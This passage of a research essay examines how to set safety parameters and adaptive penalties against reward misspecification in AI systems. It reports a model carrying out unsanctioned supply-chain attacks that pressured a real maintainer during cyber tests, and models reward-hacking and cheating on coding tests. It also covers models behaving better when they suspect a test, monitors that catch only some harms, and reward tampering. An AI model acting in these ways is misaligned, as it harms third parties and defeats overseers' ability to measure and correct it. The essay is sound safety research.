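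Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one in 100 million, but an average over mostly harmless situations is a poor guide to the few dangerous ones. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, and many of the transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

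### Whether the value suits a stronger model

Developers often replace their models, and it's tempting to keep settings that worked for the old ones. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran early experiments on what happens when models become more capable but the reward stays the same. They built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting Covid restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of many sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

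With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. One of the four was the traffic task described earlier, in which cars block the highway on-ramps to raise average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, but networks above a certain size blocked the ramp. Tests on the smaller networks would have given no warning of this.

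Besides network size, three other kinds of capability each reduced true reward in at least one task: longer training, finer control over the car's acceleration and better information about infections. But the other four proxies didn't cause this drop. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks scored more points in the real game because they survived longer.

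Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad networks by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted network. This is close to what a KL penalty measures. They compared three detectors on five tasks, and each detector was close to chance or worse on at least one task.

These networks were tiny by current standards, and the researchers deliberately chose flawed proxies. Later experiments on language models have had mixed results.

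Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of these tests but scored under 10% on the complete set. By the end of training, the model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked 8% of the time, compared with 48% for the 7-billion model and 65% for the 14-billion model. Beigi and colleagues call the pattern threshold-like, though three sizes are too few to tell a threshold from a steady rise.

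A model can also cross such a line without getting bigger. At regular points in training, Beigi and colleagues asked the 14-billion-parameter model whether certain programs were correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept them, and what loophole would explain it. At some points, the model was hacking less than 5% of the time but could already answer all three questions well. Twenty training steps later, it was hacking 37% of the time. If a developer had tested the model at one of those points and then trained it a little longer, the test results would no longer have applied. More hopefully, the model's answers signaled the coming increase while its hack rate was still low.

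Model size made less difference in Çağatan and Zhao (2026), *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of simple gridworlds, and across these sizes, training widened the gap between the reward visible to the model and a hidden measure of safe behavior. The models were good enough at the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before finding a safer one.

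Comparisons of released models give mixed results on whether newer, more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one set of tasks. However, newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In June 2026, the evaluation group METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

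However, *SpecBench* found that stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had one. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured hacking rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found a downward trend in hacking among Anthropic's reasoning models, but couldn't rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks.

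These findings don't necessarily conflict. Finished models differ in training as well as capability, and a developer who notices cheating can train against it. Pan and Beigi's experiments kept the reward the same and made the model larger, which is closer to reusing an old β or λ. Lower cheating rates in new products therefore suggest that developers can fix the problem with new work, but they are weak evidence that the old settings would have been good enough.

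The best evidence for reusing a setting is the earlier finding that two language models of different sizes reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence. But a stronger model may find an exploit that its predecessor missed, and in the three-action example, one higher-scoring exploit made a nearly optimal β a poor choice.

### Whether tests predict behavior in use

In July 2026, AISI tested how well Mythos 5 could hack into a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

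Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 still went on with the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

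Here, two kinds of test give opposite results for the same model. A developer who chose settings by asking the model about situations like this one could have approved a setting under which it attacked every time.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

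| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
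| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, but that would be compatible with a failure rate of 1% even if the runs were independent. The evidence is weaker because each challenge was run three times, so the runs were not independent. GPT-5.5 had no failures either, but mostly because it ran into obstacles. Its more capable successors attacked more often. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported this increase in September.

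The newer Claude models, which showed the large drop, also suspected much more often that the challenge was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the drop to better alignment, because the newer models may have recognized the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement. When Anthropic simulated one of its own incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at "concerning rates".

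If training made the newer models safer, they should also attack less often in real use, but if they behaved well because they detected the test, they could attack as often as Mythos 5 in real use, or even more often.

A model can also behave worse in a simulation than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have behaved better if it had believed the targets were real. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that the situation isn't real. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested.

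One way to measure the effect of test awareness is to tell the model it's being tested. In a quick experiment posted on LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single environment. If the result holds up, the gap between behavior in tests and in use can change a lot between model versions, so a developer can't rely on a correction measured on an earlier version.

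Test awareness could also distort the search for a parameter. Suppose a system fails 2% of the time at one setting, whether or not it recognizes a test. At another setting, it recognizes 95% of tests and behaves well in those, but fails 20% of the time otherwise. The measured failure rates are 2% and 1%, so the developer picks the second setting, which fails ten times as often in use. None of the experiments above varied β or λ, so this is a possibility they didn't test. It could happen without any planning by the system, as long as some settings make test recognition more common and the developer chooses by test results.

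The developer could look for this by checking the system's reasoning for signs of suspicion, or by making tests look more like ordinary use. That may be difficult. In another evaluation, which included Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, AISI found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from deployment data when asked to.

Tests can also differ from real use in difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text-based games and found that most hacked more often as the games got harder. Tests that are easier than the real work will therefore tend to understate how often a model hacks. Difficulty matters during training too. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models that had stopped hacking started again when honest solutions earned too little reward. On easier problems, one of two small models kept solving them honestly, but the other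 still went back to hacking. A β that a developer chose on easy problems might therefore be too weak on hard ones.

### Loosening the value later

A well-chosen value gives no protection once someone changes it. Demski and Garrabrant worried that designers would keep adjusting the quantilizer's parameter to improve performance, and developers of reasoning models have already removed the KL penalty because it hindered learning.

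People sometimes loosen protections for good reasons. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. The attack on the software maintainer happened under those conditions. A safety argument that relies on the protections always being on doesn't cover periods when people turn them off for testing.

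Going back to a looser setting may also be riskier than using it the first time. After their 14-billion-parameter model had learned to hack, Beigi and colleagues based its reward on the complete set of tests for 80 steps, and hacking fell from 40% to 3%. When they switched back to the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps originally. The model had stopped using the loopholes but retained what it had learned about them. The experiment changed the reward rather than a penalty weight, but a developer who relaxes a penalty on a model that once hacked could well see something similar.

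A developer can treat every change to the value as a new system and repeat the tests. This would catch careless changes and still allow justified ones, such as a smaller β after a real improvement in the proxy. But if the original approval took three million clean trials, each revision needs three million more, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to decide that a small change doesn't need retesting.

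### How an error spreads

When one of these premises fails, the damage depends on which parameter the designer got wrong. The limits for the quantilizer and the scoring rule grow only in proportion to the designer's error. With a KL penalty, adding 10 points to an exploit's proxy score multiplies its odds by about 17 at β = 3.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 1. With an impact penalty, an error in λ may make no difference unless it is large enough to change the system's best plan.

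| Parameter | Unknown it stands for | How designers choose it | How an error spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer's fraction (q) | k, the average harm under the base policy that the proxy leaves out | Calculate it from an estimate of k, or try several fractions | The limit on harm, k/q, grows in proportion to k |
| KL penalty strength (β) | How highly the proxy scores the worst exploits, and how common they are under the base policy | Try several values and compare ratings or benchmark scores, or adjust β toward a KL target | An exploit's odds grow exponentially with its proxy score |
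| Impact penalty weight (λ) | How much impact the mildest disaster has, compared with useful work | Start high and lower it until the system acts, or try several values in a simulator | Behavior can jump from doing nothing to a dangerous plan |
| Scoring rule exponent (K) | L, the fastest rate at which a forecast can change the outcome | Calculate it from an assumed L and the error the designer will accept | The limit on error, L/K, grows in proportion to L |

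## Schemes that set the parameter from observed outcomes

A designer who can't calculate the right parameter can instead state an acceptable rate of harm and let observed outcomes determine the parameter. Some methods do this before deployment, using cases whose outcomes people have already labeled, and work only if future cases resemble the labeled ones. Other methods keep adjusting the parameter while the system trains or runs. Some of these work even if future cases don't resemble past ones, but the system can do harm before the parameter reaches a good value.

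### Certifying settings before deployment

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a setting as a series of statistical tests. The designer picks the highest acceptable failure rate, α, and a small probability, δ, of certifying a setting that exceeds it. The procedure has three steps:

1. List the settings to test before looking at the calibration cases.
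2. For each setting, calculate a p-value, which limits the chance of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were above α.
3. Certify the settings whose p-values are low enough, allowing for the number of settings tested.

The simplest allowance is to divide δ by the number of settings, which gives the earlier limits of 3/n for one setting and 6/n for 20. With α at 1% and δ at 5%, certifying a single setting takes 299 cases without a failure, and certifying any one of 20 takes 597.

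A designer who can rank the settings from most to least cautious can avoid the need for extra cases by testing them in that order, each at the full 5%, and stopping at the first one that fails. Then 299 clean cases are enough, however many settings are on the list. The designer has to fix the order before seeing the results. A poor order may end the search too early, but it doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

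With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting has a failure rate of at most α. The designer can then pick whichever certified setting performs best, even by reusing the same data. The procedure can also certify nothing, which is the right result if no setting is safe.

*Learn then Test* assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test breaks that assumption.

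### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter rule. For each setting, the designer adds up the losses on n calibration cases, adds B, the worst possible loss on a single case, and divides by n + 1. The designer then uses the least cautious setting for which the result is at most α.

Adding B, the worst possible loss, amounts to adding one imaginary case with that loss. With 999 real cases, a B of 1 and a target of 1%, the rule accepts a setting with up to nine failures. A target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 cases, all without a failure.

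The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. The next case is then no more likely than any other to be the worst of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most α.

This guarantee is weaker than the one in *Learn then Test* because it averages over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that marks polyps in medical images so that it would miss at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have missed more than 10% on many of the splits.

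The rule also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any case. Without this condition, the expected loss can be almost as high as B. But caution sometimes causes harm. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) compared ways of steering a simulated robot through recorded crowds. One method made the robot stand still when it was too unsure where people would go, and pedestrians sometimes walked into it.

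Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, replace this condition with a search that starts from the most cautious setting and stops before the first one that fails the test, even if a less cautious setting would pass. Their limit on expected loss is α plus a term that grows with how much a single calibration case can change the chosen setting. They also assume the loss changes smoothly with the setting.

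In a test on medical answers written by GPT-3.5, the rule removed doubtful claims. It kept the share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test* did. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives a similar guarantee under a somewhat different stability condition.

### Limiting departures with data from a safe policy

Prinster and colleagues also point out that users want to specify an outcome, such as a failure rate, while most algorithms require an instruction, such as a limit on divergence. Their main method converts a failure rate into a limit on how much more likely any action can become than under a safe base policy. A quantilizer has the same kind of limit, but here data from the base policy determine its size.

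The method starts with a limit so tight that the system follows the base policy, then gradually loosens the limit. At each step, it estimates the new policy's failure rate by reweighting the base policy's past cases. If the new policy takes an action ten times as often as the base policy, a past case with that action counts ten times. As in conformal risk control, the method adds an imaginary worst case, which it gives the largest weight the limit allows. It stops loosening the limit when the estimate exceeds α.

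Suppose the base policy has run 1,000 times without a failure and α is 1%. The weights of the real cases add up to about 1,000, so the imaginary case can weigh up to about 10 without pushing the estimate above 1%. The system can therefore make an action about ten times as likely as it is under the base policy, as a 0.1-quantilizer can. With 100,000 cases and no failures, the limit would be about 1,000. If the new policy favors actions that rarely appear in the data, the weights add up to less and the limit is lower.

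This addresses the hardest part of choosing q, estimating how much harm the base policy does. But the designer still has to know that the base policy meets the target, and the kinds of situations the system faces have to stay the same. The guarantee again has an extra term for how much one past case can change the limit, and the practical version of the method approximates the weights.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic test modeled on the design of biological molecules. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the test's rules. With the method, the researchers could keep that share near a level they chose. The search also found slightly better sequences with some limits than with no limit, but only when the limit allowed more than 60% of proposals to break the rules. That improvement is useful when a failure wastes a laboratory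 test, but few people would accept such a high failure rate if failures caused real harm.

### Tuning best-of-n to the peak of true reward

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces HedgeTune, a method for choosing n in best-of-n sampling. The developer collects a set of answers, scores each one with both the proxy and the true reward, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n selects an answer at percentile u with density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so one set of scored answers is enough to calculate the average true reward for every n. HedgeTune looks for the n at which this average stops rising.

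For example, suppose true reward equals u up to the 90th percentile and is zero above it, because the highest-scoring answers exploit the proxy. The average true reward is 0.41 for a single answer, 0.49 for best-of-3 and 0.29 for best-of-10, so HedgeTune would choose n = 3.

The search relies on a theorem that average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. The paper states this for any bounded true reward, but it is false for some. If the top 0.1% of answers in the example had a true reward of 1, the average would peak at n = 3, fall to about 0.05 near n = 45, and then climb to 0.63 at n = 1,000. A program that only looks for a flat point could return the worst n instead of the best. The developer can avoid this by calculating the whole curve.

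True rewards are much harder to obtain. The paper suggests a one-time calibration with a language model as judge, or with a reward model too expensive for everyday use. In its more realistic experiment, a larger reward model supplied the "true" scores for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in all, which is far more than people could label. HedgeTune also maximizes an average and sets no limit on how often the system does serious harm.

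A softer version of best-of-n picks among the n answers at random, favoring those with higher scores. In a controlled test where the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, a well-tuned softer version earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried the softer version on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions at a time. No single degree of softness gave both the most safe task completions and the fewest violations under every type of scoring error. A developer who calibrates the softness against one type of error may therefore choose a poor setting for another.

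### Lagrange multipliers in RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used a Lagrange multiplier, the self-adjusting penalty weight described earlier, to train a chatbot to be helpful without being harmful. People judged helpfulness and harm separately, and the researchers trained a model on each set of judgments. The reward model scores helpfulness, and the cost model gives positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to harmless ones.

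Training alternates between updating the chatbot and updating the multiplier, which follows the average cost of recent responses. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also handle images, writes the multiplier's update as

ln(new λ) = ln λ + s · λ · C,

where s is a step size and C is how far the average cost is above the limit. With s = 0.1 and C = 0.5, λ rises by about 5% if it is currently 1 and by about 22% if it is currently 4.

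Dai, Pan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Alpaca in three rounds. The share of harmful responses to their evaluation prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges found the model more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because the researchers also collected new judgments each round and, from the second round on, added prompts written to provoke harmful responses.

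A fairer test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the multiplier. This is reasonable evidence that adjusting the weight helps, although GPT-4 judged the results and seven weights are few for so wide a range.

The multiplier responds only to what the cost model detects. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of responses as safe or harmful. The chatbot can learn to exploit the cost model's errors, just as it can exploit errors in a reward model.

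The limit also applies to the average cost across responses. Dai, Pan and colleagues originally wanted every response to be harmless, but found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. As a result, 99 responses with a cost of −1 can make up for one with a cost of 50. The designer can tighten the limit by a margin, d, but then has to choose d.

Later methods change parts of this design. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. It also describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reverses the goals, maximizing safety while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness. Before training, the model fell 0.24 points short of that minimum.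 After training, it met the minimum on held-out data and its safety score improved, although learned models produced both scores.

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed using multipliers to limit overoptimization. Dai, Chen and colleagues tested a version of this method. They first trained models without a KL penalty, then compared the models' proxy scores with their scores from a gold reward model to find the point where further optimization stops helping. The developer then trains a new model with multipliers that hold it at that point.

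The original method used a smooth function to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1. Dai, Chen and colleagues found that this made the multipliers react too slowly, so they stayed high long after the model had met the limit. Cutting them off at −1 and 1 worked better. A developer who uses this method no longer has to guess a penalty weight, but does need a gold model and some training runs that are deliberately taken too far.

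### Adjusting the weight after every loss

Training with a multiplier usually ends before deployment. Lekeufack and colleagues instead adjust a system while it is running, with a rule simple enough for them to prove a guarantee without any assumption about how future cases arise. After each decision, someone or something measures a loss between 0 and 1. If λ is a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises, the update is

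new λ = λ + η(loss − α),

where α is the target for average loss and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a step with no loss lowers it by 0.005. This resembles the controller that OpenAI used in 2019 to hold KL divergence at a target, but here the system's actual losses drive the adjustment.

In the test with the robot and the recorded crowds, λ set how strongly the robot avoided people, and the target was an average distance of two meters from the nearest person. With step sizes of 100 or more, the robot reached its goal in about 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With a step size of 50, it hit someone because λ didn't rise fast enough when people came near. So the robot's safety still depended on the step size, which the designer had to choose in advance. Even in the safe runs, the robot sometimes came within about 1.3 meters of a person,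 because the target applied only to the average distance.

Overman and Bayati apply this update to a penalty modeled on attainable utility preservation. At each step, an AI agent scores every available action for usefulness. Several weaker models, called overseers, also score each action, along with a baseline action that the designer assumes is safe. An action's penalty is the sum of the gaps between each overseer's score for that action and its score for the baseline. The system takes the action whose usefulness score minus λ times its penalty is highest, and the update then changes λ.

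They prove that for any sequence of states, even one chosen by an adversary, the average loss over the first t + 1 steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1).

Here λ₀ is the starting value of λ, and λ̄ is the value at which the system always takes the baseline action. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, the baseline causes no loss, every other action has a positive penalty, ties go to the baseline, and λ₀ is at most λ̄ + η.

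The proof is short. Every step changes λ by η(loss − α), so adding up all the changes shows that the average loss is exactly

α + (final λ − λ₀)/(η(t + 1)).

Once λ reaches λ̄, the system takes the baseline action, the loss is zero, and λ cannot rise. A single step adds at most η, so λ never exceeds λ̄ + η. Substituting this bound for the final λ gives the theorem.

### The unknown that remains

The designer no longer has to guess the right λ, but the guarantee depends on λ̄, which the designer usually doesn't know either. Suppose λ̄ is 20, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1. The system can cause up to 201 more units of loss than the target allows, and the theorem guarantees an average loss within 0.01 of the target only after 20,100 steps. The table gives the number of steps for other values, all with λ₀ = 0.

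| λ̄ | Steps needed with η = 0.1 | Steps needed with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,100 | 300 |
| 20 | 20,100 | 2,100 |
| 200 | 200,100 | 20,100 |

A better proof couldn't remove this dependence. Overman and Bayati construct a case with two actions, a safe baseline and a harmful action that scores higher for usefulness. If α is 0.05 and λ has to reach 20 before the system chooses the baseline, the system takes the harmful action 211 times in a row.

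The λ required depends mostly on the overseers. Let G be the largest gain in usefulness that any action offers over the baseline, and let m be the smallest penalty on any harmful action. Overman and Bayati show that the system causes no loss once λ is at least G/m. With G = 10 and m = 0.5, this threshold is 20. If the overseers barely distinguish one harmful action from the baseline, so that m is 0.05, the threshold rises to 200. To know how long the system might take to become safe, the designer therefore has to know how well the overseers recognize the harm they are worst at recognizing. Errors in the overseers' scores can reduce m by up to twice the total error.

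A larger η reaches the target sooner, but it makes the system swing between extremes. If η is 40 and α is 0.05, one loss raises λ by 38, and each harmless step then lowers it by 2. The system may follow only the baseline for many steps and then suddenly return to almost no restraint.

Starting with a high λ is usually a better solution. If λ₀ is at least λ̄ + η, λ never rises above its starting point, so the average loss never exceeds α. The designer doesn't need to know λ̄ exactly, only a number that is certainly higher. The drawback is that λ can take a long time to fall. With λ̄ = 20, λ₀ = 100 and η = 0.1, it takes 16,000 harmless steps to reach 20 if α = 0.05, and 800,000 if α = 0.001. Either delay may be acceptable for a system that makes thousands of small decisions an hour.

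Starting with a high λ doesn't solve the problem of an empty safe range. In the earlier example with three plans, the system goes straight from doing nothing to the dangerous plan once λ falls below about 1.43. Suppose that plan causes a loss of 1, with α = 0.05 and η = 0.1. The loss raises λ, the system does nothing for 19 steps, and then it carries out the dangerous plan again. The average loss is 5%, which equals the target α.

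This happens because the update lowers λ whenever losses are below α. If a low enough λ leads to harm, the average loss tends toward α instead of zero. A designer who sets a target of 5% should expect an average loss of about 5%, even where a fixed λ could have achieved almost no loss with little downside.

### Results in text-based games

Overman and Bayati tested their method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers, each watching for one kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty. Each result below averages ten runs of 100 steps, all starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.1.

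| Target | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35 | 0% | 250 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 40 | 6.1% | 316 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49 | 8.2% | 332 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 56 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54 | 30.0% | 435 |

Violation rates were close to every target in both games. The 15% target did not reduce reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, but reduced it by about a fifth in *Pendragon Rising*. On coding tasks, the rates of harmful outcomes also stayed within four percentage points of their targets, but at a 5% target the system solved only about half as many tasks as it did without restraint.

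The results are better than the theorem requires. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, λ peaked at 0.82 on average with the 5% target, so in at least some runs λ̄ must have been 0.72 or more. The theorem then allows an average loss of about 13% after only 100 steps. The measured loss of 6.2% is encouraging, but it comes from this game and these overseers, and losses in another environment could be closer to the limit.

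The setup also made the theorem's assumptions easier to meet than they would be in most real uses. Sonnet 4.5 both played the game and labeled the violations, and it labeled every available action before the system chose one. The baseline was the action with the fewest labeled violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the baseline had zero loss by definition, even when every available action was harmful.

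### When losses are hidden, late or irreversible

The update can respond only to observed losses. If a monitor misses half of all violations, the update holds the observed rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in the measured loss matter less over time, provided they average out to zero. A consistent bias remains however long the system runs.

Late observations cause a smaller problem. If every loss is observed within D steps, the system can cause at most D more units of loss than the theorem otherwise allows. This extra loss is tolerable for a bug that someone finds the next day, but not for harm that takes years to appear.

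The baseline has to be safe too. Suppose the baseline causes harm 2% of the time and the target is 1%. Losses then keep raising λ until the system always takes the baseline, and the harm rate stays at 2%. Doing nothing may not be safe, as in the earlier example of the driverless car. Lekeufack and colleagues require only that losses become low after several cautious steps, which allows for a vehicle that needs time to stop. They note that a designer needs domain knowledge to establish even that.

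The most serious limitation is that the update raises λ only after a loss, which is too late if the loss is an irreversible disaster. The theorem doesn't rule out such a disaster even when λ starts at λ̄, because the bound still allows one unit of loss beyond the target. Setting a very low target doesn't help much either. A target rate of one in a million permits a disaster on the first day, and it permits ten over ten million steps. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and say it should complement monitoring of individual actions.

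A designer could count near misses as losses instead, as in the robot test, which measured distance to pedestrians. Near misses happen often enough to guide the update, and they do no lasting damage. But the designer then needs to know how often a near miss turns into a disaster, and some disasters may happen without any near misses first.

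## How an adaptive scheme could be checked

Overman and Bayati's guarantee holds only if the baseline action, the overseers and the loss signal all work as assumed. A designer can test most of these assumptions before deployment, but a few can be tested only while the system is running.

### Whether a larger λ reduces harm

The theorem requires harm to stop once λ is large enough, but harm can increase before λ reaches that point. Suppose the system can take the baseline action (usefulness 0, penalty 0), a harmless action (usefulness 10, penalty 4) or a harmful one (usefulness 7, penalty 2). It takes the harmless action when λ is below 1.5, the harmful one when λ is between 1.5 and 3.5, and the baseline action when λ is higher. Raising λ from 1 to 2 therefore causes harm. A controller that starts at λ = 5 lowers λ to about 3.5, where the system starts causing harm, then raises λ and lowers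 it again. Its average loss settles at the target, although any fixed λ below 1.5 would have caused no harm.

The designer can find such reversals by running held-out cases at many values of λ and plotting the harm rate. This takes little computation if the cases are separate. In their coding experiment, Overman and Bayati saved every candidate patch with its scores and test results, so they could replay the controller at any target without running the agent again. In a game or a long project, a different choice at one step leads to different situations later, so the designer has to rerun the system for each λ.

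With this kind of penalty, raising λ never makes the system switch to an action with a larger penalty. A reversal can therefore happen only if the overseers score a harmful action as closer to the baseline than a harmless one, so the saved scores can also help locate possible reversals.

The sweep should measure harm itself, because a system that does less isn't always safer. In the gridworld with animals, the agent with a fixed weight did more harm in summer than the agent with an adjusted weight, even though it stood still for longer (up to 24 steps in a row, compared with 14).

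The choice of baseline needs its own test. Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing it with a 10% target, and harm rates stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%. This suggests that the exact choice doesn't matter much when a safe option is available. Their experiment didn't include tasks without a safe option, because at least two of the three candidate patches for each task never had a planted vulnerability.

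If a sweep finds no reversals, then reversals aren't common in the tested cases, but there could still be a new kind of harm that the overseers score almost the same as the baseline.

### Whether the loss signal catches harm

The designer can plant known harms and count how many the loss signal catches. Let s be the share of harms it catches, f the share of harmless steps it wrongly flags, and h the true harm rate. The observed rate is sh + f(1 − h), so

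h = (observed rate − f)/(s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If the signal misses half of all harms and never raises a false alarm, the formula gives a true rate of 10% for an observed rate of 5%, which matches the earlier result. To hold the true rate at 5%, the designer must set the target at 2.5%.

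The catch rate is itself an estimate. If the signal catches 50 of 100 planted harms, its catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%, so an observed harm rate of 5% means a true harm rate of roughly 8% to 12.5%.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. If f is 3% and the target is 1%, the observed rate stays above the target even when the system takes only the baseline action. λ then rises indefinitely, and the system never does anything useful.

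Catch rates can be very low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that monitored agents handling transactions and found that it recognized only about a fifth of the failure patterns. At that catch rate, an observed failure rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 50%. In one part of the data the judge reported no failures at all, and the paper concludes that such a result can't bound the true rate without independent human labels.

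The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is weak (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If s is 20% and f is 5%, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the estimate of h by almost seven points.

The formula is valid on new data only if s and f stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's accuracy on 164 pairs of review comments, applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, and listed this assumption as a limitation. The assumption is especially doubtful for a controller. As λ rises, the system stops taking the actions that overseers object to, so the remaining harms are mostly ones the overseers missed. If models similar to the overseers produce the loss signal, they will probably miss many of the same harms. The designer should therefore measure the catch rate on actions the system would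 still choose at the current λ. Even then, the result applies only to harms like the planted ones.

### Whether the system can influence the signal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes when a system benefits from interfering with the process that produces its reward. The system must be able to change that process in a way that increases the reward it observes. It may observe more reward this way than by doing the intended task.

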